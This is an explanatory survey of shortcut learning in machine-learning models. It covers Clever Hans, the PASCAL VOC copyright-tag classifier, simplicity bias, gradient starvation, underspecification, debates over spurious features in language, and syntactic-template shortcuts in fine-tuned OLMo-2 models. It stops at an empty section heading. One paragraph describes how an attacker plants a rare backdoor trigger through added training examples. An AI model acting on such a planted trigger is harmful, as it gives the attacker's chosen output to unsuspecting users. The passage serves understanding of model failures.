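# Hidden shortcuts learned from safe-looking training data, and the errors they cause

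## What a hidden shortcut is

Shortcut learning, also called the Clever Hans effect, is a common failure of machine-learning models, which are computer programs that learn a task from examples. A model learns to rely on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in its examples, then makes mistakes when that feature is missing or points to a wrong answer. This can happen even when there is nothing wrong with any of the examples.

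Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher who exhibited him in the early 1900s. He tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and also seemed able to read, spell and keep track of the calendar. A commission investigated in 1904 and correctly found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained how the horse got his answers. He compared tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which nobody present did. When shown number cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests when he did not. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men did know the sum.

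Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. The signal was a tiny movement. People bent forward a little to watch the hoof and jerked their heads up when the count reached the right number, without knowing they did either. Pfungst checked this by giving the signal on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. An ordinary show would not have revealed that Hans relied on this signal, because the questioner nearly always knew the answer.

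### The copyright tag

A similar case turned up about a century later in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. Researchers train a classifier on correctly labelled pictures instead of writing rules for recognising, say, a horse. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The researchers then run a held-out test, in which they try the classifier on pictures from the same collection that they had set aside.

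*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes a picture as statistics about its small patches. The two scored almost the same on held-out pictures of horses. The network's average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks the true horse pictures above the rest, was 81.60%, and the Fisher vector classifier's was 80.45%. The researchers then traced each classifier's score back to the pixels that had contributed to it and drew the result as a heatmap. The network's heatmap was brightest on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner.

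Much the same group later ran more tests on the classifier. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report that about one fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they cut the tag out of a picture, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari. It classified other horse pictures by the horse and rider, or by wooden hurdles. The tags had gone unnoticed for years, and Lapuschkin and colleagues remark that people never look through a collection this large exhaustively.

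The neural network also used a shortcut. It classified some aeroplane pictures by the padding at their edges, which the researchers had added only because the network needed square inputs. They had missed this shortcut when they went through the heatmaps by eye.

### Cues, correlations and shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a toy example in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort these pictures by at least three features: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. It learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the layout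 changed.

A cue is any property of an input that a model can use to predict the answer, so shape, white pixels and position are all cues here. The intended feature is the property that the designers want the model to use, here shape. Geirhos and colleagues admit that the choice of intended feature is subjective, and nothing in the training pictures shows that shape is the right choice. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the answer that holds in the training data but not everywhere the model will be used. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and works on ordinary test data.

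A hidden shortcut works on a held-out test because people make the training and test sets by randomly splitting one collection, so any link in the training set also exists in the test set. An external test uses data from another source, such as a different hospital, and can expose the shortcut if the link doesn't hold there. If the second hospital has the same practices as the first, the test would not expose the shortcut.

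These definitions are not universal. In statistics a spurious correlation is one with no causal link behind it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which go together because both follow the phase of the moon. Machine-learning researchers usually have only a pile of observations, and they must guess at causes from those. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) therefore defines the matter by comparing two situations. Split the input into a core part *c* and a spurious part *s*, and let *y* be the answer. Then:

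- in training, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) ≠ P(*y* | *c*), so *s* adds information about the answer even when *c* is known;
- in deployment, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) = P(*y* | *c*), so *s* adds nothing.

Shortcut learning means the model relies on *s*. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that the field still has no single formal definition, and that a good one should cover both the high test accuracy and the missing causal link. The choice of definition can matter in medicine, though it doesn't for the stars and moons.

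### A fault that no single photograph contains

Suppose that a team wants a model to recognise skin cancer and collects 1,000 photographs. The figures are invented.

| Invented example | Ruler in the picture | No ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Harmless mole | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The pattern could arise without anyone intending it, because doctors measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers end up next to cancers. People have raised the same concern about real collections of skin photographs.

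A careful reviewer who checks the 1,000 pictures one at a time will correctly pass them all, because each is sharp and has the correct diagnosis, and a ruler is a normal thing to find beside a lesion. The problem is that rulers appear in 475 of the 500 cancer pictures but only 25 of the 500 mole pictures, which the reviewer can't detect by judging each picture on its own. The same cancer picture with a ruler would do no harm in a collection where half the cancers and half the moles have rulers, because the link between rulers and cancer is a property of the dataset rather than of any single picture.

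When reviewers check training data item by item and report that they "look safe", they have checked for wrong labels, forbidden content and anything else that a single item can show. They have not checked for patterns that appear only across items. Anyone who thought of counting rulers would find the fault in an afternoon, but a reviewer has to think of it first. A photograph also has lighting, skin tone, hair, a camera model, a crop and a background, and a reviewer would have to tabulate each of them against the diagnosis, and then combinations of them.

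The causal and deployment definitions can classify the ruler differently. If the model is used in a clinic where doctors have the same habit, the ruler will still predict cancer there, although it does not cause it. The link is then spurious under the causal definition but not, at least in that clinic, under the deployment definition. Even there, the model would be of little use, because it would mostly flag lesions the doctors already found suspicious.

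Average accuracy is a poor guide here because the rule "ruler means cancer" is right on 95% of these photographs. Researchers therefore divide the data into groups. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, forms them by crossing the label with the suspect attribute, which here gives the four inner cells of the table. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy among the groups. For the ruler rule it is zero, because the rule fails on every cancer without a ruler and every mole with one. Trained models rarely rely on a shortcut so completely, but *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes that models that lean too heavily on shortcuts can be accurate on average and no better than guessing where the link between shortcut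 and label is absent or reversed. The measure is limited because somebody must identify the cue before anyone can form the groups.

A correlation between a cue and a label in the training data also does not prove that a model uses the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) make this point in *UNMASK* with MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high in pairs that contain the word "never" as in pairs that do not (an odds ratio of 2.86). To test whether models rely on such cues, Ravuru and Srivastava removed suspect cues from sentences with small edits that kept the meaning, and measured how the predictions changed. Of ten cues that had passed their statistical checks, the language model BERT relied on nine and a related model,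 RoBERTa, relied on six, although both had trained on the same data. One therefore has to check separately for a correlation in the data and for a model's reliance on it.

### What a shortcut is not

Every model makes some random errors, for instance on a blurred photograph or a lesion that would puzzle a specialist too. These errors are spread across the data, while errors from a shortcut are concentrated in particular groups, such as the cancers photographed without rulers. More data of the same kind tends to reduce random error, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that simply making a dataset bigger does not remove opportunities for shortcuts.

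Memorisation, or overfitting, means a model has learned rules that give the right answer on its training examples but not on new ones from the same source. A held-out test detects memorisation but not a shortcut, which also works on the held-out examples. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that the horse classifier had "overfitted" its dataset. The quotation marks are theirs, and they are appropriate because the tag also worked on held-out pictures.

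Leakage means that the training input contains the answer, or information that nobody will have when the model is in use. Examples would be predicting yearly salary from a column of monthly salaries, or training a skin classifier on pictures with the diagnosis printed in the corner. Leakage also refers to having pictures of the same patient in both the training and test sets, where memorisation can raise the test score. The border between leakage and shortcuts is a bit blurry. A ruler that a worried doctor placed in the picture carries some of that doctor's opinion, but unlike a printed diagnosis, rulers will still be present when the model is used in the clinic.

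An attacker can plant a trigger, or backdoor, by adding training examples that teach the model to produce a chosen output when it sees a chosen cue, such as an odd string of characters. The model may learn much the same kind of rule as it does from an accidental shortcut, but the attacker knows the trigger and chose it to be rare, so that the model behaves normally for everyone else. The ruler, by contrast, is in half the pictures, and nobody chose it as a cue.

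### Shortcuts in text

In text, the cue can be harder to identify than a tag in the corner of an image. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) sort textual shortcuts into three types: the presence of certain words, the writing style, and the concepts discussed. They planted an example of each type in collections of reviews and trained BERT to predict the ratings. They then tested it on reviews where the shortcut was linked to the rating in the same way as in training, and on reviews where that link was reversed.

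| Type | Planted link | Accuracy, same link | Accuracy, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | "Honestly" appears more often the higher a Yelp rating is | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| Style | Formal wording goes with high Yelp ratings, casual wording with low ones | 60.8% | 41.5% |
| Concept | A passage on a beer's aroma goes with high ratings for its palate, one on its appearance with low ratings | 78.8% | 66.4% |

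In the concept case, the shortcut depended on whether the review included a passage about aroma, regardless of whether that passage was praise or complaint. These results come from the strongest setting, where every five-star review contained "honestly" and no one-star review did, so the size of the drops is little evidence of how often such shortcuts occur in practice. The results do show that BERT could learn all three types.

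A variant of the occurrence test suggests that searching for suspicious words can miss a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues opened each review with a sentence saying where the reviewer wrote it, and paired countries with high ratings and cities with low ones. None of the places in the test reviews appeared in the training reviews, but BERT's accuracy still fell from 65.0% to 38.1% when they reversed the pairing. BERT had therefore learned something about countries and cities in general, which no single place name in the training data would have revealed.

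## Theory: why training favours shortcuts

A model will learn a shortcut if that is the best way to match the labels in its training data. For example, in the invented skin photographs from the previous section, the ruler agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time. Suppose the look of the lesion, the intended feature, agrees with it only 90% of the time, because some cancers look harmless and some moles look alarming. Suppose also that the two cues are independent given the diagnosis, so a harmless-looking cancer is as likely to have a ruler beside it as an alarming one.

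### When the shortcut is the best answer

With independent cues, the best rule adds up their log-odds. The ruler is right 19 times for every time it is wrong, so its weight is ln 19 = 2.94. The look is right 9 times for every time it is wrong, so its weight is ln 9 = 2.20. Each cue counts as +1 if it points to cancer and −1 if it points to a mole. Since half the pictures show cancers, the formula needs no other term:

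ln [P(cancer) / P(mole)] = 2.94 × ruler + 2.20 × look

The model answers "cancer" when the total is above zero.

| Ruler | Look of the lesion | Total | Probability of cancer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Alarming | +5.14 | 99.4% | Cancer |
| Yes | Harmless | +0.75 | 67.9% | Cancer |
| No | Alarming | −0.75 | 32.1% | Mole |
| No | Harmless | −5.14 | 0.6% | Mole |

A model that predicts cancer whenever a picture shows a ruler is right on 95% of held-out pictures, while a model that used only the look of the lesion would be right on 90%. A team that compared the two on those pictures would pick the ruler model. But its accuracy would be 50% in a clinic where doctors placed rulers at random, and it would miss every cancer in a clinic that used no rulers.

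The model has still learned something about lesions. Without a ruler, it gives an alarming lesion a 32.1% probability of cancer and a harmless-looking one 0.6%. If the clinic without rulers knew about the problem, it could lower the threshold for "cancer" to 20% and get 90% of its cases right.

The fault here is in the data, not the training. Reweighting the pictures so that rulers were equally common in both classes would reduce the model's weight on the ruler to ln 1 = 0. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such cases structural failures. They cite a real network for skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show, so the most accurate model for that collection has to use the ink.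 But the ink would not be there if the model were helping to make the diagnosis.

### Simplicity bias

This calculation can't explain every shortcut. If the lesion's appearance matched the diagnosis in every picture, its weight would be infinite and the ruler would add nothing. Neural networks sometimes rely on the ruler even then, and the reason must be how they learn.

Researchers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small batch of examples, works out how a tiny change to each number inside the network would change the error, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce that error. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argue that this procedure has an extreme bias towards simple features. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes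 using that feature. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie on one side of it and all the negative ones on the other, but four are needed if the two classes alternate in five bands. Their everyday example is telling white swans from bears. Colour is a simple feature that works except on polar bears, while shape is complex but almost always works.

To see which features a network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled features among the examples so that they no longer predicted the label. In one dataset, each example had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and each of the 250 predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling all 249 complex features did not change the trained networks' accuracy, but shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance. The networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with those alone when the researchers removed the simple one.

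The researchers found the same with pictures. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, so that a zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pairs perfectly by the digit and ignored the photograph. One of the four, GoogLeNet, told the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

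In the most surprising result, a simple feature was right only 95% of the time and complex features were always right, but the networks used only the simple one. Their test accuracy was about 94% to 95%, although they could have reached 100%, and an extensive search over training settings did not help. The log-odds calculation would have predicted that the networks would use the complex features.

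Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer of units between input and output. The input has one simple feature, one feature with three alternating bands, and many columns of noise. After training, the weight on the simple feature is larger than the weight on the banded one by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, and the banded weight has barely moved from its random starting value.

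All of these datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that earlier demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic data because the field had no general definition of a feature. They define features rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real spurious features are simple. A ruler seems simpler than the look of a melanoma, but counting straight pieces is much harder in a photograph than in a dataset built for the purpose.

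### Gradient starvation

Learning one cue can also stop a network from learning another, because it removes the errors that would have taught the network the second cue. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a fuller theory of it in *Gradient Starvation*.

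The effect depends on cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers. If the network gives the correct label log-odds of *m*, the error on that example is ln(1 + e^−*m*), and the example's influence on the next adjustment is proportional to 1/(1 + e^*m*). At the start of training, *m* is about 0 and this factor is 0.5. Once the network has learned from the ruler alone to give the correct label log-odds of 4, the factor is 0.018, about 28 times smaller. The picture then contributes almost nothing to training, although the network may have learned nothing from it about lesions. Only the exceptions, such as cancers without rulers, still have much influence, and they are few.

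Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another when strengthening the first in the training data weakens the trained network's response to the second. Formally, d*z*₂/d(*s*₁²) < 0, where *s*₁ is the strength of the first feature and *z*₂ is the response to the second. They prove that this happens when the two features differ in strength and overlap slightly in the examples. The proof covers two classes, two features and a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters during training, an idealisation called the neural tangent kernel regime.

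A slight change in the training data can make a network learn a shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the clouds, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the clouds slightly apart, leaving a narrow gap, and the network learned a nearly straight boundary that ignored the vertical coordinate. Neither longer training nor several common methods of discouraging overfitting restored the curved boundary.

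Their evidence from photographs is more mixed. They trained a network to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. The network's accuracy was 94.6% on average but 40.4% on the worst group. Hair colour is visible in the pictures, so the network seems to have learned too little from a good feature.

Their test with coloured digits is less clear. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training pictures. The researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the pictures, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. The network scored 23.7% when colour mostly disagreed with the label, while a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. But colour was the better predictor in training, so the log-odds calculation already explains why the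 network followed it. A penalty on large outputs, a form of regularisation, raised the score to 68.4%. That suggests the network could have learned more about shape, though the researchers had used the test setting to tune the penalty.

Pezeshki and colleagues use the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so training doesn't push it to learn chess, even though the book contains the information it would need. They think the harm comes from failing to learn chess, and that learning the arrows as well would be harmless. They also point out that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting if the dominant feature keeps working after training.

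### Failures on easy tasks

A model can rely on a cue even when the cue is no simpler than the intended feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks made as easy as possible. In these tasks, the intended feature always predicts the label, a linear boundary on it is enough to separate the classes, and the cue is less reliable. Their running example is a set of pictures in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

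In the simplest version, each animal has two features, shape and background, and each feature is either +1 or −1. The maximum-margin classifier leaves the widest possible gap between its boundary and the nearest examples. It ignores the background completely, however strongly background correlates with shape, as long as there are some exceptions. A spurious correlation alone is therefore not enough to cause the failure, but Nagarajan and colleagues identify two further conditions, either of which is enough to cause it.

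They call one of these conditions a geometric skew. Real pictures of cows differ from each other, and a classifier needs larger weights to separate many of them than to separate a few. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this on standard image collections and took it as given, without explaining it. The maximum-margin classifier is also the one that does the job with the smallest weights. It could separate every animal by shape, which takes large weights. It could instead use the background for the many ordinary pictures and add just enough shape to correct the few exceptions, which is cheaper. Let *q* be the size of the weights needed to separate the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to separate all the pictures that way. The weight *w* on the background then satisfies

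1 − 2√*q* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*q* − 1.

If *q* is 0.04, *w* is at least 0.6. Switching the background then lowers the correct animal's score by at least 1.2. The training pictures nearest the boundary had a score of only 1, so the classifier would get them wrong. If the exceptions are as numerous as the ordinary pictures, *q* is close to 1 and *w* is close to 0.

The other condition, a statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. Suppose the background in the two-number version agrees with the label in 95% of pictures. At the first step every example has about the same influence, so the weight on the background grows by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for every 1 that the weight on shape grows. Later steps should undo this, but the adjustments become tiny once the network classifies nearly everything correctly. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's share of the output, relative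 to shape, is at most proportional to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/ln *t*, where *p* is how often the cue agrees with the label and *t* is the training time. For *p* = 0.95 the numerator is ln 19, which was the correct weight for the ruler but here is part of an error that should shrink to zero. Because the denominator is a logarithm, halving the bound requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million.

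They tested the statistical skew on neural networks by making two copies of a set of pictures and adding a cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large. Duplicates do not change the geometry, so any difference had to come from the frequencies. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the balanced one.

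One of their experiments shows how inspecting data can miss a shortcut. They tinted most pictures in a collection of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, with no link between tint and animal. When every test picture was green, accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. No viewer would see this correlation, and a table of tints against animals would not have revealed it, although someone could have computed it from the images.

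### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) brings some of these effects together by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The ruler calculation used only predictivity.

In one study, researchers generated inputs from two hidden features and made one more available by multiplying it by a larger number. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data and counted only the extra reliance on the more available feature, because some reliance on a less accurate cue can be correct. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the more available one. With enough extra availability, they favoured it even when it was right less often than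 the other. The bias grew with more layers and was small in linear networks.

In images, a feature's availability can depend on something as simple as its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each partly predicted the label, and an image network relied too much on the larger shape. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds shown against land or water. Although the bird itself was 99% predictive of the label, the network used the background far more than the best classifier would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on land birds shown against water and water birds shown against land.

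The paper's theory gives a formula for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Let *a* be a feature's availability and *μ* a number that rises with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*. In the paper's conversion, a feature that is right 99% of the time has *μ* = 2.33 and one that is right 85% of the time has *μ* = 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is about 2.25 times as available. The formula is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size, because it depends on several approximations and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative. The same analysis shows no availability bias in linear networks.

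### Equal scores, different cues

D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts, though these theories might suggest they would learn the same one. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores, which may behave differently elsewhere.

They illustrate the idea with an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. In an invented example, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. In the standard model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% with the first pair and about 5% with the second.

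D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data. The copies differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the starting values and the order of the examples. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. A similar test across skin types gave only weak evidence of systematic differences.

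In their language experiment, they trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the test. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other jobs. The correlation between these results and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, so models with almost the same test score differed widely in how much they relied on gender.

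This does not contradict simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues gave the networks one feature that was much simpler than the rest, and the networks consistently relied on it. When several cues are about equally easy and useful, small accidents of training could plausibly determine which one a network learns. Inspecting the data could have revealed the ruler, and perhaps that it was easy to learn, but when several cues are equally good, inspection cannot reveal which one a particular copy of a model has learned.

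### From small networks to large ones

The proofs above cover linear classifiers, networks with one hidden layer, and idealised networks so wide that their internal features hardly change during training. Large language models are very different because they learn their features from huge amounts of text before anyone fine-tunes them for a task. That early training might make either the intended feature or a cue easier to use, and the proofs do not determine which. The proofs also require someone to define the features in advance, which is possible for a coloured digit but not for everything in an English sentence.

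Experiments fill part of this gap. Hermann and colleagues found the same background effect in image networks already trained on a large general collection. D'Amour and colleagues found large differences between copies of a much bigger image model. Even their BERT, with 340 million parameters, is small next to the language models of 2026, and we can't infer from any of these results how often those models fail.

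More recent theory is also limited to small or idealised networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analyses linear networks with the neural tangent kernel and adds experiments. In one, measured availability rose when the cue agreed with the label more often, so in practice availability is hard to measure separately from predictivity. On Waterbirds, the measure identified a shortcut that the network learned faster than the true label but could miss another that the network learned later, so a search based on availability can overlook cues that are slow to learn. The 2026 proof for the XOR model, a task where the answer depends on whether two inputs match, also concerns a small problem whose features the researchers specified in advance.

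### The dispute over "spurious"

All of this theory assumes that someone has already decided which feature is the intended one, but in language that decision is contested. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that when the task is to understand language, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. A film review that contains "amazing" is more likely to be positive, but a competent reader would not judge by that word alone, because it also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences. In their ideal two-label dataset, P(*y* | *xᵢ*) = 0.5 for every word *xᵢ*, and only combinations of words carry information about the label.

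They also show why such data is so hard for people to collect. Suppose a person draws reviews from an ideal pool but discards each negative review containing "amazing" with probability *r* and draws again. For every positive review with the word, an average of 1 − *r* negative ones remain, so the share of positive reviews among those with "amazing" is 1/(2 − *r*). With *r* = 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't change this share and only makes the bias easier to detect. At a 1% significance level, the bias would typically be detectable after about 2,000 occurrences of the word.

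Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs much like MNLI, and found that a very large number were correlated with a label. The two with the strongest evidence for the "neutral" label were "for" and "to", which no reviewer would think suspicious. They then gave a trained model single-word inputs. The average probability of the associated label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for strongly correlated words than for words with little correlation. In a model for a second dataset, RTE, the difference was only 2.2 points.

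Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all these correlations alike. He thinks it also matters whether the label would stay the same if only the feature changed. For example, changing a director's name in a review should not change the reviewer's opinion of the film, but changing "amazing" to "dreadful" probably would. Correlations with features like the director's name are more worrying, because correlations without a causal basis often fail to hold in text from other sources.

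*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that for many features, neither principle is right. The word "not" alone does not determine whether a review is positive, but removing it can reverse the review's meaning, so a good model has to respond to it. The paper argues that such features are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to anyone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. Under the deployment definition from the previous section, the word would be spurious only if the model were used on text where the link no longer held. That definition seems better for judging errors in use, while the stricter one suits testing whether a model understands language.

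The choice also affects how researchers test a model. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter and check that the answer stays the same. It distinguishes these from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest edit that should reverse the answer. A model that ignored "not" would pass an invariance test on that word but misread every review that said a film was not good.

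## Experiments that tie sentence patterns to subjects

In text, the cue can be the grammatical pattern of a sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models learn to link such patterns with subjects. A model that did might treat a question as one about geography because of its grammar. Earlier work had found that certain patterns recur throughout training data and that models repeat them in their own writing.

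A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs often in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. "When was Hamlet written?" has the same template, so in English as a whole the template is a poor predictor of subject. It could become a good predictor in a training set where most questions of this form were about places. Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive in a domain (a subject area or task) when P(template | domain) is much larger than P(template), the template's share of the whole dataset.

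As with the rulers, no single question would look wrong. But software can label parts of speech automatically, so a reviewer who suspected a link between a particular sentence pattern and a subject could check for it.

### Five versions of one question

Shaib and colleagues test a model with five versions of each prompt.

| Version | Example | Same template? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
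| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

A model that understands the question should answer "France" to the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions. The antonym and disfluent versions have no sensible answer, so a model that still answers "France" may be responding to the template. It may also have memorised that Paris goes with France and give that answer whatever the question.

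To tell these explanations apart, Shaib and colleagues also put the same pair of names into a template from another domain. A model that had memorised the pair would still answer "France", while one that relied on the template would often give a different answer. They call the original combination of names and template in-domain and the new one cross-domain.

### The planted link

The researchers first built a link between sentence patterns and subjects into the training data, so that they would know what the models had learned. They took facts from T-REx, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, in which each fact is a pair of names and a relation between them, such as Paris, France and "country". Their 21,606 training examples covered 17 relations about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each relation had its own sentence template, which was used for all of its examples. If the relations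 were equally common, each template would make up about 6% of the dataset.

They then fine-tuned the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open language models already trained on 3 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of ordinary text. For the country relation, a model had to complete sentences such as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The table gives the accuracy of the Instruct models, which were also trained to follow instructions. Each cell lists in-domain accuracy first, then cross-domain accuracy.

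| Version | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The largest model's score on the exact wording fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another relation. The average drop across all six models was 0.51. The base models, which had no instruction training, gave similar results. Larger models scored higher on in-domain paraphrases, but size didn't reduce the drop on the exact wording. The 13-billion-parameter Instruct model also scored as high on antonyms as on synonyms in-domain, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that grammar can override meaning.

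The well-known nonsense prompt, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", belongs to the disfluent version, which uses random words. On this version, the Instruct models scored only 0.13 to 0.24 in-domain, and the base models scored 0.07 to 0.28. In an MIT news article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe wrote that models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense. That is a fair description of the antonym results if an antonym sentence counts as nonsense, but the models in this experiment usually failed on random words.

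The low disfluent scores also suggest that the cue was more than a sequence of parts of speech. The disfluent sentence for the country relation, "Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under", has the same parts of speech in the same order as the training sentence. A model that relied on that order alone would complete both with "France" about equally often. The synonym sentence, "Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to", has much more in common with the training sentence, including its general meaning and small words like "is" and "a". The models probably relied on some mixture of these.

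Under Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relies on templates should do well in-domain on both antonym and disfluent prompts, and a model that relies on particular words should do badly on both. The planted models did well on antonym prompts but badly on disfluent ones, so they fit neither description.

Some of the antonym sentences also keep more of the meaning than you would expect from the label. The one for the country relation is "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking a detachment from something roughly means being connected to it, so the two reversals nearly cancel out, which makes the score of 0.93 less surprising.

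### Sentences that name no relation

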